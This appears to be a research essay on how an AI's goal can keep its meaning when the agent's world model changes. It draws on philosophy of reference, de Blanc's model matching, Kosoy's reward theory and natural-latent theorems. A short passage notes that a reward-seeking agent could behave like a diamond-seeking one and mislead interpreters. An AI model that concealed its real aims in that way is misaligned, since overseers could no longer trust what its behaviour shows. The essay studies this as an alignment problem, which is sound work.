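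Eligibility must be weighed against fit, the extent to which an interpretation makes what people say come out true. An invented example shows how much the result depends on their relative weight. Suppose a jeweller accepts 100 sentences, of which 97 are true if "diamond" refers to diamond and 90 are true if it refers to carbon. Suppose also that the definition of diamond takes 12 symbols and that of carbon takes 5. If the score is the number of true sentences minus λ times the length of the definition, diamond scores 97 − 12λ and carbon scores 90 − 5λ. Diamond wins only if λ is less than 1. If λ is greater than 1, "diamond" refers to carbon, and an agent asked for diamonds could fulfil the request by delivering soot. Lewis gives no value for λ. He calls the trade-off vague and accepts that some indeterminacy will remain.

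Quine's rabbits are a harder case for Lewis. He concedes in a footnote that rabbit stages and undetached rabbit parts seem only a little less eligible than rabbits, if at all. His proposal therefore rules out the glass bead but may not determine whether to count diamonds or diamond stages.

To apply this to an AI, an interpreter would need a ranking of candidate concepts by naturalness. The length of a definition depends on the language it is written in, and an AI may have a short internal code for something that takes pages of English. Lewis dealt with this by choosing one official language, whose basic predicates stand only for perfectly natural properties. That makes the measure objective but almost impossible to use, because nobody can write out "cat" in terms of mass and charge. Williams also thinks that Lewis's version has implausible commitments and considers several alternatives.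 (Natural latents may provide a mathematical form of eligibility that does not start from physics.)

### Samples and what they have in common

Saul Kripke and Putnam argued instead that what a word refers to depends on the history of its use. Putnam (1973), in *Meaning and reference*, attacked the assumption that a speaker's state of mind determines what their words apply to. Mandelkern and Linzen (2023), in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, retell his example of Twin Earth, where the liquid in the rivers looks and tastes like water but has a different chemical composition, XYZ. Before anyone knows chemistry, people on the two planets have the same beliefs about what they call "water". Yet the word refers to H₂O on Earth and to XYZ on Twin Earth, because those are the liquids that each community has been calling by that name.

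In Kripke's idealized account, someone first attaches a word to a sample, and later speakers learn the word from earlier speakers. A word for a substance refers to whatever shares the sample's underlying nature. A perfect imitation was therefore never a diamond, even if no jeweller could have detected it. The word "diamond" doesn't refer to the glass bead either, because the bead had no part in how the word came into use.

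A sample belongs to more than one kind. The first stone that anyone called a diamond was also a crystal, a piece of carbon and a mineral, and pointing at it does not determine which of these kinds the word refers to. Something else must determine that, perhaps the speaker's intention or eligibility in Lewis's sense. Lewis also thought that causal theories of reference work less reliably than their supporters suppose. He preferred to include causal facts in a description, such as "the trees that are the source of my word 'beech'".

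An interpreter who uses a causal theory of reference needs a causal history of the AI, including where its training data came from and what the people who produced the data were dealing with. The results can be awkward, as in Lewis's example of a brain that has always been in a vat, connected to a computer that supplies its experiences. On a causal theory, the brain's word "Vienna" refers to a part of the computer program, because that part produces its Vienna experiences. Similarly, Dreamer 4's diamond detector traces back to entries in Minecraft's event log, so on this view the detector represents blocks in a game. If engineers moved such an agent to a real mine, its history would contain no gemstones for the detector to represent.

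### Making sense of the whole agent

A third approach, radical interpretation, works out a stranger's beliefs, desires and meanings all at once, from scratch. Donald Davidson and Lewis each described a version in the 1970s, and Chalmers (2025) compares the two in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*. Davidson's interpreter may use only the person's behaviour, while Lewis's may use every physical fact about the person. Both look for the interpretation that makes the person most reasonable.

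An agent's behaviour does not fully determine its beliefs and desires, because both can change together without changing what it does. Suppose an agent chooses a sealed box that nobody will ever open over a coin worth 5 to it. It may be 90% sure that the box holds a diamond rather than glass, and value a diamond at 10 and glass at 0. The box is then worth 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 0 = 9. Or it may be 90% sure that the box holds glass, and value glass at 10 and a diamond at 0. The box is again worth 9, so the agent makes the same choice. Lewis showed more generally that swapping both the probabilities and the values of two possible worlds does not change behaviour, so long as the agent's evidence and actions are the same in both.

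An interpreter can choose between the two readings by preferring the one that makes the agent more reasonable. If the box came with a jeweller's certificate, an agent that is 90% sure the box holds glass has ignored its evidence, so the first reading is better. This works well for people, who mostly want sensible things. It is riskier for an AI, because the interpreter is often trying to find out whether the AI wants sensible things. If a reward-seeking agent still behaves like a diamond-seeking one, an interpreter who presumes sensible aims will conclude that it wants diamonds.

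This approach requires a record of the agent's behaviour, preferably including what it would do in situations that have not come up. Such a record is more feasible for an AI than for a person, since engineers can run copies of the system under any conditions they like. Chalmers adds a third version of the project, in which the interpreter starts from computational facts (a network's structure, weights, activations, inputs, outputs and history) and relevant facts about its environment. He finds two principles behind most theories of what an internal state represents. The first is that a state represents what it carries information about, so a diamond state should occur when diamonds are around. The second is that a state represents what it is used for, so a diamond state should lead to behaviour directed at diamonds. The information principle works well for perception but less well for abstract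 ideas such as democracy. The use principle handles abstract ideas better but often leaves several interpretations open. Most philosophers therefore think neither principle is enough alone, and combining them is increasingly common.

Chalmers aims to produce a "thought log", a running list of what a system believes and wants, with entries such as "Goal: I win this game of chess." He insists that the entries be whole statements because a list of active concepts would not distinguish a plan to kill humans from a plan not to. He admits that there is no complete theory of how to derive such entries from computational facts, and he expects the work to take decades.

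### Do language models' words refer at all?

Some philosophers and linguists doubt that the word "diamond" refers to anything when a language model produces it, because the model learned the word from text. Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argued in 2020 that a system trained only on text has no causal contact of its own with the things words are about, and so can't intend to refer to them. *The Vector Grounding Problem* (Coelho Mollo and Millière, 2023) traces the worry to an older thought experiment by Stevan Harnad, in which someone who knows no Chinese tries to learn it from a Chinese–Chinese dictionary, where every definition is written in more characters they can't read.

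Mandelkern and Linzen reply with the case of Luke, who reads the sentence "In 1931, Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete" and texts it to a friend. The sentence is false, because Gödel proved this, but it is still about Peano. Luke therefore refers to Peano despite never having met him and having only one substantial belief about him, which is wrong. If ants happened to trace the same sentence in the sand, they would refer to nobody. Luke, unlike the ants, belongs to a community whose use of the name leads back to Peano. A model's training text has the same history, so its words may inherit their reference in the same way. Mandelkern and Linzen leave open whether a model belongs to the community in the relevant sense, and whether it has even a child's minimal, unspoken intention to follow common usage.

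Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever drop the intention. In *Making AI Intelligible* (2021) they propose that a system can denote whatever object is the dominant causal source of a body of information it received in training. Coelho Mollo and Millière also rely on causes and history, and they think that models tuned on human feedback are especially likely to achieve reference. They argue that cameras and bodies are neither necessary nor sufficient for it. *Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023) objects that it is unclear what such reference achieves if it is not evidence of understanding. It would at least matter for a goal term, because a request for diamonds needs the right referent whether or not the system carrying it out understands anything.

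Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025) give the most thorough reply to all of them in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*. They argue that words need a speaker's intentions to have any definite meaning. When a person says that a bat is stuck in the window, the person's intention determines whether "bat" means the animal or the sports equipment. They add that even borrowing a name requires an intention, and cite Kripke's remark that someone who hears "Napoleon" and gives the name to a pet aardvark has not borrowed it. They use the name "Muhammad", which millions of people share, to argue against Cappelen and Dever. Either the name has no single dominant source, or its dominant source is a famous boxer, in which case a chatbot that tells some other Muhammad his credit score is talking about the boxer.

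Part of their case rests on the doubtful claim that a model encodes "bat" as the same vector whether it means the animal or the equipment. That is true of the first step, when the model looks up each piece of text in a table. But as Coelho Mollo and Millière explain, the model then builds representations that depend on the surrounding words, and those can differ between the two meanings. This does not refute the argument about intentions, but it removes one reason for thinking that a model couldn't have anything like intentions.

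Hattiangadi and Schoubye end with a thought experiment that resembles Putnam's shuffle. A community speaks English*, which has the same grammar as English but very different meanings, and its texts have exactly the same statistics as ours. A model trained on those texts would have the same weights and outputs as one trained on ours. Hattiangadi and Schoubye use this against Harvey Lederman and Kyle Mahowald's comparison of language models to photocopiers, whose copies keep the meaning of the original. They conclude that the model was never sensitive to meaning. A follower of Kripke and Putnam could accept the thought experiment and conclude instead that the two models refer to different things, like the speakers on Earth and Twin Earth. Either way, someone who had the weights could not tell which community the model came from without also knowing its history.

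*Beyond Hooking Onto the World* (Rhee, 2026) takes a more recent position between these camps, suggesting that language models may have a derivative kind of reference, acquired through language. A model would represent "diamond" as a profile that is spread over many numbers and mixed with other profiles, and would recover it by computation that depends on context. If so, there may be no single variable for a programmer to point to.

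The inheritance view explains well why a chatbot's false sentence about diamonds is still about diamonds. But reference that requires so little is not much help to someone who wants diamonds made. Luke's word "Peano" refers to Peano, but if Luke had to find Peano using only his own beliefs, he would find Gödel. Similarly, a model could use "diamond" to refer to diamonds without being able to tell them from zirconia, and an agent that relied on the model's judgement would collect both.

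## Translating a goal by matching the structure of two models

An agent that replaces its model of the world still has the old model and a goal defined in that model's terms. If both models describe the same world, they should have roughly the same structure, so it may be possible to match their states and translate the goal into the new model's terms. De Blanc developed a method like this in his 2011 paper.

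### Two maps and a score

The method applies to models with a finite number of hidden states. At each step the agent acts, the model moves to a state that depends on the action and the previous state, and the new state produces an observation. Chance can play a part in both. Two kinds of matrix describe such a model completely:

- a transition matrix Tˣ for each action x, whose column j gives the probabilities of the next state when the agent takes action x in state j
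- an output matrix A, whose column j gives the probabilities of the various observations in state j

The subscript 0 marks the old model and 1 the new one.

The translation map φ goes from the new model to the old because the old utility function U is defined only on old states. The map can be uncertain. For example, it can give a new state a probability of one half of corresponding to each of two old states. In matrix form, φ has a row for each old state and a column for each new state. The new utility function is U ∘ φ, which means applying φ first and then U. The utility of a new state is the average utility of the old states it may correspond to, weighted by their probabilities under φ.

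De Blanc wanted φ to depend only on the structure of the two models, not on the labels on their states. If the models are the same apart from their labels, φ should match them up exactly, and if they are nearly the same, φ should come close to doing so.

De Blanc makes "nearly the same" precise by combining two existing ideas. The first is bisimulation, which *ExTra* (2019) describes as a relation between states that have the same long-term behaviour. For example, two vending machines with different mechanisms are in bisimilar states if both respond the same way to every sequence of coins and buttons. De Blanc applies the idea to whole models by asking whether each can simulate the other. This requires a second map, from the old model to the new, which he calls φ⁻¹ although it need not be a true inverse. To predict the result of an action in the new model, one translates the current state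 into the old model with φ, applies the action there, and translates the result back with φ⁻¹. In matrix form this is φ⁻¹T₀ˣφ, read from right to left, and it should be close to T₁ˣ.

The second idea, Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how badly one probability distribution approximates another. If p is the true distribution and q the approximation, the divergence is

D(p ‖ q) = Σ pᵢ ln(pᵢ / qᵢ).

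The divergence is zero when the two distributions agree. If something is certain to happen and q gives it a probability of one half, the divergence is ln 2, or about 0.69. If q gives a probability of zero to something that can happen, the divergence is infinite. For two matrices, D is the sum of the divergences between their columns.

The method looks for the φ and φ⁻¹ that minimize

Σₓ D(T₁ˣ ‖ φ⁻¹T₀ˣφ) + D(A₁ ‖ A₀φ) + Σₓ D(T₀ˣ ‖ φT₁ˣφ⁻¹) + D(A₀ ‖ A₁φ⁻¹).

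The first two terms measure how well the old model simulates the new one, and the last two measure how well the new model simulates the old. The formula printed in the paper has φ⁻¹A₀φ and φA₁φ⁻¹ in the output terms, but those matrices have the wrong sizes to be multiplied. The paper's text instead describes A₀φ and A₁φ⁻¹, whose sizes are compatible, and the maps it reports lie very close to an optimum of the corrected formula.

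### A corridor with an extra cell

De Blanc tested the method on an agent that believes it is in a corridor of four cells. It can move left or right, and it stays put if it walks into an end wall. It can see whether it is at the left end, at the right end or somewhere between. Its goal is to stand at the right end, so U is 1 there and 0 elsewhere. These are the matrices of the old model, with the observations in A₀ in the order left end, between, right end:

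```
T₀ (left)      T₀ (right)     A₀
1 1 0 0        0 0 0 0        1 0 0 0
0 0 1 0        1 0 0 0        0 1 1 0
0 0 0 1        0 1 0 0        0 0 0 1
0 0 0 0        0 0 1 1
```

The agent then discovers that the corridor has five cells:

```
T₁ (left)      T₁ (right)     A₁
1 1 0 0 0      0 0 0 0 0      1 0 0 0 0
0 0 1 0 0      1 0 0 0 0      0 1 1 1 0
0 0 0 1 0      0 1 0 0 0      0 0 0 0 1
0 0 0 0 1      0 0 1 0 0
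0 0 0 0 0      0 0 0 1 1
```

It seems natural that the agent should still go to the right end. De Blanc allows that, at a stretch, it might stop one step short because the corridor is longer than expected, but any other answer would be strange.

His program searched by hill-climbing, which means starting from random maps and making changes that improve the score until none does. Different starting points led to several different stopping places. The best of ten runs gave this φ:

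| | New 1 | New 2 | New 3 | New 4 | New 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Old 2 | 0 | 1 | 0.503 | 0 | 0 |
| Old 3 | 0 | 0 | 0.496 | 1 | 0 |
| Old 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

and this φ⁻¹:

| | Old 1 | Old 2 | Old 3 | Old 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New 1 | 1 | 0.014 | 0.001 | 0 |
| New 2 | 0 | 0.715 | 0 | 0 |
| New 3 | 0 | 0.270 | 0.283 | 0 |
| New 4 | 0 | 0 | 0.715 | 0 |
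| New 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The new end cells match the old end cells, and the new middle cell is split about equally between the two old middle cells. The new utility is the bottom row of φ, which is 1 for the fifth cell and 0 for the others, so the goal moves to the new right end, as it should.

The match can't be perfect. Moving left from the new fourth cell leads to the third. In the old model the same move goes from the third cell to the second, and φ⁻¹ maps that second cell to the new third cell with a probability of only 0.270. The divergence for this prediction is −ln 0.270, or about 1.3. The total divergence for the reported maps is about 6.9.

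De Blanc also multiplied the maps together to see how much information survives a round trip. Going from old to new and back almost restores the original state. (The paper prints one entry of φφ⁻¹ as 0.137, but multiplying the matrices gives 0.001. With the printed figure, the probabilities in that column would add up to about 1.14.) Going from new to old and back, the new middle cell returns to itself with a probability of only 0.276, because mapping five cells through four loses information. De Blanc overstates this result when he describes the second round trip as close to perfect too.

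The loss doesn't affect this goal, but it could affect others. If the agent's goal had been the old third cell, the new utility would be the third row of φ, giving about 0.5 to the new third cell and 1 to the new fourth. The agent would go to the cell beside the right end. That is correct if the programmer meant "one step from the right end" and wrong if she meant "two steps from the left end". The old model doesn't record which she meant, because both descriptions refer to the same cell in a corridor of four.

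The right end is also an unusually easy goal to translate, because the agent can see when it is there. The new fifth cell always produces the observation "right end", and the fourth is the only old cell that does so, so any φ that mapped the fifth cell entirely to other cells would have an infinite score. The example shows that the method can carry over a goal tied to an observation, but most things people care about are latent variables.

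De Blanc called the method ad hoc and noted that it is impractical for large models. A model with only 30 yes-or-no variables has about a billion states, so each of its transition matrices has more than 10¹⁸ entries. The method also requires both models to have the same actions and observations. That is reasonable when one agent revises its own model, but a person and an AI have different senses and ways of acting.

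### Diamond or glass in a sealed box

Suppose the goal depends on a latent variable, such as whether a sealed box holds a diamond or a piece of glass of the same weight. The agent can wait or press a button that replaces diamond with glass and glass with diamond. Its camera shows the same closed box whatever the agent does. The old model has two states, diamond and glass, and U is 1 for diamond and 0 for glass. The new model has the states carbon lattice and silica instead, and otherwise works the same way.

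The correct φ matches diamond with carbon and glass with silica. It predicts every action and observation perfectly, so its score is zero, the lowest possible. A swapped φ, which matches diamond with silica and glass with carbon, also scores zero, because waiting still leaves the contents alone, pressing the button still exchanges them, and the camera still shows a closed box. But U ∘ φ is now 1 for silica and 0 for carbon, so the agent's goal has become glass.

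A better search would not help, because both maps are already optimal. Hill-climbing from random starting points is as likely to end at one as at the other. A compromise that matched each new state half with diamond and half with glass would score about 5.5, which is worse than either map, so the method favours a definite match over an uncertain one. Any method that uses only structure and ignores labels has the same problem. This is a small case of the permutation argument, in which shuffling the referents of terms leaves every sentence's truth value unchanged.

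Whether the swap changes the agent's behaviour depends on where its new beliefs come from. If the agent translates its old beliefs with the same swapped maps, its beliefs and values are swapped together, so its choices stay the same. But suppose the new model was trained separately, on factory records, and makes the agent 90% sure of carbon. With the swapped goal, waiting is worth 0.1 and pressing the button is worth 0.9, so the agent presses the button and probably turns a diamond into glass.

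A less artificial example would have fewer symmetries, because the model would include facts such as that real diamonds scratch glass and conduct heat far better. Such facts help when the differences are large. But the score measures differences in prediction, and these may be small where the difference in value is large. Suppose a crude sensor on the box reads "hard" 99% of the time for diamond and 98% of the time for glass. Swapping the two then raises the score by only about 0.014, compared with the 6.9 that the corridor's extra cell made unavoidable. In a model that contained both, the best-scoring map could swap diamond and glass if that allowed a slightly better fit somewhere else.

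Later work on bisimulation provides better measures of how far apart two models are, but these need to know the goal in both. Tao, Xu and You (2025), in *A Generalized Bisimulation Metric of State Similarity between Markov Decision Processes*, define a distance between a state s of one model and a state s′ of another:

d(s, s′) = maxₐ { |R₁(s, a) − R₂(s′, a)| + γ W(P₁, P₂) }.

Here R₁ and R₂ are the rewards for action a in the two models, γ is a number below 1 that discounts future rewards, and P₁ and P₂ are the distributions over next states. W measures how much probability must be moved between states, and how far, to turn one distribution into the other. It is the smallest possible total of the amount moved times the distance between the two states. The best achievable values of s and s′ provably never differ by more than d. If two models match except that rewards differ by up to 0.1 per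 step, and γ is 0.9, then d is at most 0.1/(1 − 0.9) = 1.

Tao and colleagues also bound how much an agent can lose by using a strategy from one model in the other, given a map from new states to old. This bound would be useful to an agent changing its model, but it requires a reward in both models, and de Blanc's agent has one only in the old model. If the swapped φ supplies the missing reward, the distance between diamond and silica is zero. The theorem still holds, but it guarantees that the agent will do well at the wrong goal.

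### Giving the same value to states that look the same

Another response to a symmetry is to require the goal to respect it. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) does this with a robot hand and a button on a two-by-two grid. A person watches from below, can't see how far away things are, and gives feedback on what the hand does. Some reward functions that differ from the person's fit all the feedback equally well. For example, a function could add a point to the person's reward for pressing in one arrangement of hand and button and subtract a point for pressing in its mirror image. The ambiguity disappears if the reward has to be the same for arrangements that are rotations or reflections of each other. This assumption is sensible here because nobody cares how the scene is oriented. In the sealed box, the same assumption would give diamond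 and glass equal value, and so remove the goal.

Lang and Forré use human feedback as well as structure, so their setting is closer to that of a person instructing an AI. They assume that a person values a course of events by adding up its features, such as how simple a piece of code is, each weighted by how much the person likes it. A linear ontology translation converts the AI's features into the person's by weighted sums. If one exists, and it also reproduces what the person believes on seeing each observation, then the AI's features can express the person's goal. The feedback may still fail to identify that goal. In one of their examples, an evaluator rates four pieces of code and misses a security flaw in one. A goal that rewards security flaws then fits the ratings as well as her real goal does. Adding a fifth piece of code, with a flaw she notices, makes it possible to identify her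 real goal, provided that the AI's designers know what she noticed and what she missed.

Vanessa Kosoy, one of the two researchers behind the theory of value based on computations, had earlier considered a problem much like the sealed box. Kosoy (2019), in *Reinforcement learning with imperceptible rewards*, describes an agent with two actions, one leading to a state worth 1 and the other to a state worth 0. The agent doesn't know which is which, and it makes the same observation every time, so it can never learn what to do. Kosoy attributes this to the reward being attached to states that are only labels in a model. This is like caring about the welfare of a Flying Spaghetti Monster whose condition makes no difference to anything.

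Kosoy's remedy is to identify a state with its observable consequences, meaning the probabilities of everything the agent could observe after every possible course of action. A reward function defined on these consequences applies to any model with the same actions and observations, so it needs no translation. The agent can still care about things it isn't looking at. Kosoy imagines a box in which levers bend scrap metal into paperclips. The agent can open a shutter to look inside, but this ruins the paperclips, so it has to keep the shutter closed most of the time. The hidden paperclips still have value because opening the shutter would reveal them. She proves that for every reward function of this type, some experiment gives an estimate of the current reward that is right on average.

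This covers most diamonds, since a scratch test would tell them from glass even if nobody carries it out. But diamond and glass must have the same value in a box that can never be opened. A similar problem arises when an agent is destroyed. If its observations stop, everything that might happen afterwards has the same observable consequences for it. A bodyguard robot would then have no reason to block a bullet with its body, because it would value the future the same whether its client lived or died. Kosoy considers several ways around this, but each has drawbacks.

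Someone also has to write the reward function. *Reinforcement learning with imperceptible rewards* suggests starting from a goal defined in one model and extending it, but gives a reason to doubt that de Blanc's map would do this correctly. If a state behaves exactly like a coin toss between two others, its reward has to be halfway between theirs, and his method doesn't ensure this.

### One fixed model beneath every hypothesis

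Kosoy later outlined a different approach, which defines the goal as a reward r on the states of a single model that never changes. Every hypothesis the agent considers must be a refinement of this fixed model, meaning that it comes with an interpretation map ι from its own states to those of the fixed model. The map must send the hypothesis's starting state to the fixed model's starting state and respect the fixed model's constraints on actions and observations. The reward in any hypothesis is then r ∘ ι. This has the same form as U ∘ φ, but the map is part of the hypothesis from the beginning, so the agent never has to search for one when it adopts a new hypothesis.

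The fixed model has to be vague enough for many worlds to fit it. De Blanc's four-cell corridor would be too exact. Counting from the left, the new corridor's fourth cell would have to match the old right end, but an agent there doesn't see an end wall. A vaguer model might have only three states, called left end, between and right end. Moving right from "between" leads either to "between" or to "right end", with any probability from 0 to 1. Corridors of four, five or a hundred cells all refine this model, and in all of them the goal is the right end.

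Kosoy expresses the vagueness with sets of probability distributions rather than single distributions. As she explains in AXRP's *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy* (2022), a podcast interview, an agent that uses such sets judges each action by its expected result under the least favorable distribution in the set, then chooses the action that does best. An agent that knew only the three-state model would have no reason to move, because in the worst case it never gets past "between". The more specific hypotheses, which can use ordinary probabilities, make planning possible.

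The proposal is a better account than de Blanc's of what it would mean for a goal to survive a change of model, but it makes strong assumptions. The designers must write a fixed model that the true world refines, and they can't correct it later. Every hypothesis must also come with an interpretation map, which a trained network does not have. The fixed model's vagueness seems hard to get right, since a strict model excludes worlds the agent might be in, while a loose one allows many interpretations of the same world. If the fixed model leaves open how likely the sealed box is to hold a diamond, it allows two interpretations of the box, one that maps carbon to "diamond" and one that maps silica to it. No observation favours either, so the agent's goal depends on the weights it gave them at the start. If the weights are equal, the agent is indifferent between waiting and pressing the button.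 Kosoy acknowledges that it is unclear what such an agent can be guaranteed to learn when observations can't separate its hypotheses.

If an AI is to pursue a person's goal, Kosoy thinks it should adopt the person's starting beliefs along with their utility function, so that its plans make sense from the person's point of view. In her view, the AI could still do better than the person because it can have other means of observing and acting, including a computer it can program, which in effect lets it consider more hypotheses.

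### Matching a vocabulary by changing one thing at a time

Changing the world and watching how a machine's variables respond gives a person evidence that she can't get by comparing two finished models. Marconato, Passerini and Teso (2023), in *Interpretability is in the Mind of the Beholder*, use this evidence to define when a machine's variables match a human vocabulary. They compare the process to turning knobs that each control one human concept, such as the colour or the size of a stone. If turning the size knob changes one of the machine's variables in a way the person can follow, she can name that variable "size".

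In the simplest case, where each concept can change without affecting the others, the definition sets two conditions for every machine variable that is supposed to have a human meaning. Each concept needs at least one such variable.

1. The variable depends on only one human concept. As long as that concept stays fixed, forcing the others to change has no effect on the variable.
2. On average, the variable always rises, or always falls, as the concept increases.

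The first condition excludes the "diamond" variable that responds to black velvet. If every diamond in the training photographs lay on velvet, checking the variable against those photographs wouldn't expose the problem, but moving one of those diamonds to white cloth would. Labels alone don't ensure the condition holds. Marconato and colleagues describe networks trained to report the shape and size of a white figure, with correct labels for both, on images where the figure is always in the centre. When the figure later appears near the corners, the variables for shape and size can also carry information about its position.

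The second condition excludes a variable that contains the right information in scrambled form, such as one that is high for small and large stones and low for medium ones. It allows a variable that is high for glass and low for diamond, which is the swap from the sealed box. The swap is harmless here because a person who puts a known diamond in front of the camera sees the variable fall and learns that low values mean diamond. If the box stays shut, turning the knob has no effect on the machine's input, and no variable meets the definition.

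A match of this kind also requires far less labelling. Suppose there are 20 yes-or-no concepts. If the machine's variables contain the same information but mix the concepts together, finding the correspondence can take up to 2²⁰ (about a million) labelled examples. If the variables match the concepts, changing each concept once is enough, so the number is closer to 20.

The definition extends to groups of variables. A machine might record an object's position as a distance and an angle, while a person thinks of its horizontal and vertical position. The two pairs can match even though no single variable in one matches a single variable in the other. The second condition then requires that the person can anticipate how one group changes with the other. Marconato and colleagues leave this to experiments with users.

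Human concepts also affect one another. Heating a piece of metal changes its colour, but a machine could have variables that track temperature and colour with no link between them in its causal model. Both variables would pass the test with the knobs, because the person is heating real metal, but the machine's own model would predict that heating leaves the colour unchanged. Similarly, an agent with good variables for heat and for diamond could plan to clean its diamonds in a furnace, where they would burn. Marconato and colleagues therefore consider a stronger condition, called causal abstraction. It requires that a change have the same result whether one works out its effects on the human concepts and then translates them, or translates the change and then works out its effects in the machine's model. This is close to de Blanc's test of whether one model can simulate the other, except that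 here a person has already named the variables.

The approach needs someone who can change one concept at a time and say what she changed, which is easy with stones on a table but much harder with happiness. The labels have to come from the person whose vocabulary is being translated, since two people may use the same word differently. Marconato and colleagues also found no existing measure suitable for concepts that affect one another. Their definition can be used to test a variable that someone has already found, but it doesn't guarantee that the machine has a matching one, whereas the theory of natural latents does guarantee this under certain conditions.

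## When a concept is guaranteed to exist in another agent's model

Quine's rival theories suggest that two models can make the same predictions but have little else in common. Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, accept this in general but look for exceptions: latent variables so closely tied to the observations that any other model with the same predictions must contain them in some form.

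### Two agents and two observables

Two agents, Alice and Bob, each have a model of the same two observables, X₁ and X₂, which could be two batches of tests on one stone. Wentworth and Lorell make two assumptions.

- Agreement: Alice and Bob give the same probability to every combination of values of X₁ and X₂. They may disagree about other observables.
- Mediation: each agent has a latent variable Λ that accounts for everything X₁ and X₂ have in common. Once you know Λ, learning X₁ tells you nothing more about X₂, so P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) P(X₂ | Λ). The bias of a loaded die mediates between its rolls, for example, because one roll is evidence about the next only through what it reveals about the bias.

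Their latent variables can otherwise differ in any way. Alice wants to be sure that hers is a function of Bob's, so that anyone who knew the value of his could work out the value of hers.

She can be sure of this if her variable also satisfies redundancy, meaning each observable alone is enough to determine the variable. For example, you can determine a bicycle's colour from any small patch of a photograph of its frame. A variable with both properties is a natural latent. Wentworth and Lorell's standard example is the temperature of a gas at equilibrium. You can determine the temperature from any sizeable portion of the gas, and once you know it, you can learn almost nothing about the molecules in one portion from those in a distant one.

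### The two theorems

The main theorem is that a mediator determines every redundant variable. The proof is short when there are two observables and no noise. Suppose Alice can compute her variable from X₁ by one rule and from X₂ by another, so the two rules always give the same answer. Bob's latent variable is a mediator, so X₁ and X₂ are independent once its value is fixed, and so are the answers computed from them. But those answers are always equal, and a quantity that is independent of an exact copy of itself can't vary. Alice's variable therefore has a single value for each value of Bob's, which makes it a function of his.

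The second theorem is that only natural latents come with this guarantee. Bob could use X₁ itself as his latent variable, since X₁ and X₂ are trivially independent given X₁, which satisfies mediation. For the guarantee to hold, Alice's variable must therefore be a function of X₁. Bob could also have chosen X₂, so her variable must be a function of X₂ too. Together, these two requirements are the redundancy condition. If Alice and Bob both use natural latents, each determines the other, so the two variables are the same except for their labels.

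The proof also shows that the guarantee requires little of Bob's model. If his latent variable is X₁, he may have nothing more than a stored photograph, and Alice's concept exists in his model only in the sense that someone could compute it from the photograph. Wentworth and Lorell give an informal reason to expect more than this. A natural latent contains the least information that any mediator can, so a system that can use only limited information to make its predictions will tend to keep the natural latent and drop the rest. That seems right for many trained networks, but the theorems don't cover it.

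### Three examples with numbers

Real observations are noisy, so the conditions usually hold only approximately. The conditional entropy H(Y | X) measures, in bits, how uncertain Y remains on average once you know X. It is 0 if X settles Y and 1 if Y is still a fair coin toss. The redundancy error ε_red is the larger of the entropies that remain in Alice's variable after seeing X₁ alone and X₂ alone. The mediation error ε_med is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the actual distribution and one in which mediation holds exactly. If Λ is the mediator and Λ′ the redundant variable, then

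H(Λ′ | Λ) ≤ ε_med + 2ε_red.

A comment under Harwood and Gillen (2026), *Small Steps Towards Proving Stochastic → Deterministic Natural Latent*, describes two strings of random bits whose first halves are identical. In the smallest version, X₁ consists of the bits S and A, and X₂ of the bits S and B, where S, A and B are separate coin tosses. S is an exact natural latent because you can read it from either observable, and once you know it, only the unrelated bits A and B are left. Bob's variable may be S with its values swapped, S together with A, or S together with some random noise of his own. In each case his variable determines S, and the bound is 0.

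In Wentworth and Lorell's example, Carol flips a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times, notes the median (in effect, whether heads or tails came up more often), and then flips it 1,000 more times. At the start, she considers every bias equally likely. The bias mediates exactly between the two batches. The first batch determines its own median, and the second leaves an average of 0.058 bits of uncertainty about that median, nearly all of it from coins that are close to fair. The theorem therefore guarantees that the bias determines the median to within 2 × 0.058, or about 0.12 bits. Tracking the two redundancy errors separately lowers this bound to 0.058 bits, and the actual uncertainty is about 0.04 bits.

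The median is not itself a natural latent, because it doesn't mediate between the two batches. If the first batch had 900 heads, the second probably had about 900 too, and knowing that both medians were heads doesn't explain why the counts are so close.

**A noisy copy.** Let X₁ be a fair coin toss and X₂ a copy of it that is wrong 10% of the time. If Alice uses X₁ as her variable, mediation is exact, but X₂ leaves

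−0.1 log₂ 0.1 − 0.9 log₂ 0.9 ≈ 0.469 bits

of uncertainty about it. The bound is 0.94 bits for a variable that contains only 1 bit, which says almost nothing, since someone with that much uncertainty could guess wrong more than a third of the time. Separate tracking gives 0.469, and no bound can be lower than that, because Bob could use X₂ as his latent variable and be wrong about Alice's in one case out of ten.

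Larger observables lower the bound. Suppose a stone is equally likely to be diamond or glass, and each test is right 90% of the time, independently of the others. If X₁ and X₂ each contain five tests, either one alone leaves only 0.043 bits of uncertainty about whether the stone is diamond, and the bound falls to 0.086 bits. Wentworth and Lorell recommend grouping many small observables into a few large ones for this reason.

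### Variables that nobody can read exactly

You can't determine a coin's exact bias from 1,000 flips, and many useful variables are like this. A comment under an earlier post by Wentworth and Lorell, *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)* (2025), gives the example of a bathroom whose temperature affects both whether the mirror is foggy and whether you have goose pimples. If the two signs go together closely enough, then once you have looked at the mirror, you learn almost nothing more about the temperature from your skin, though you still don't know the temperature. The temperature is then a stochastic natural latent, which means that you can learn about as much about it from either observable as from both. The translation theorems are about deterministic natural latents, whose values you can determine from either observable alone. In the bathroom, that would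 be something like whether the temperature is in the range where the mirror fogs.

The post claimed to prove that whenever a good stochastic natural latent exists, a good deterministic one does too. Harwood and Gillen worked through the proof for about 20 hours and found a fatal flaw. A year later, Lorell (2026) gave a new proof in *Redux stochastic natural latent implies deterministic*, using language models to help find it and the proof checker Lean to verify it. It shows that if the errors of the best stochastic latent add up to e, some deterministic latent has errors that add up to at most 1,771 × e. Commenters have since reduced the constant to 96 and shown that it can't be lower than 1.948.

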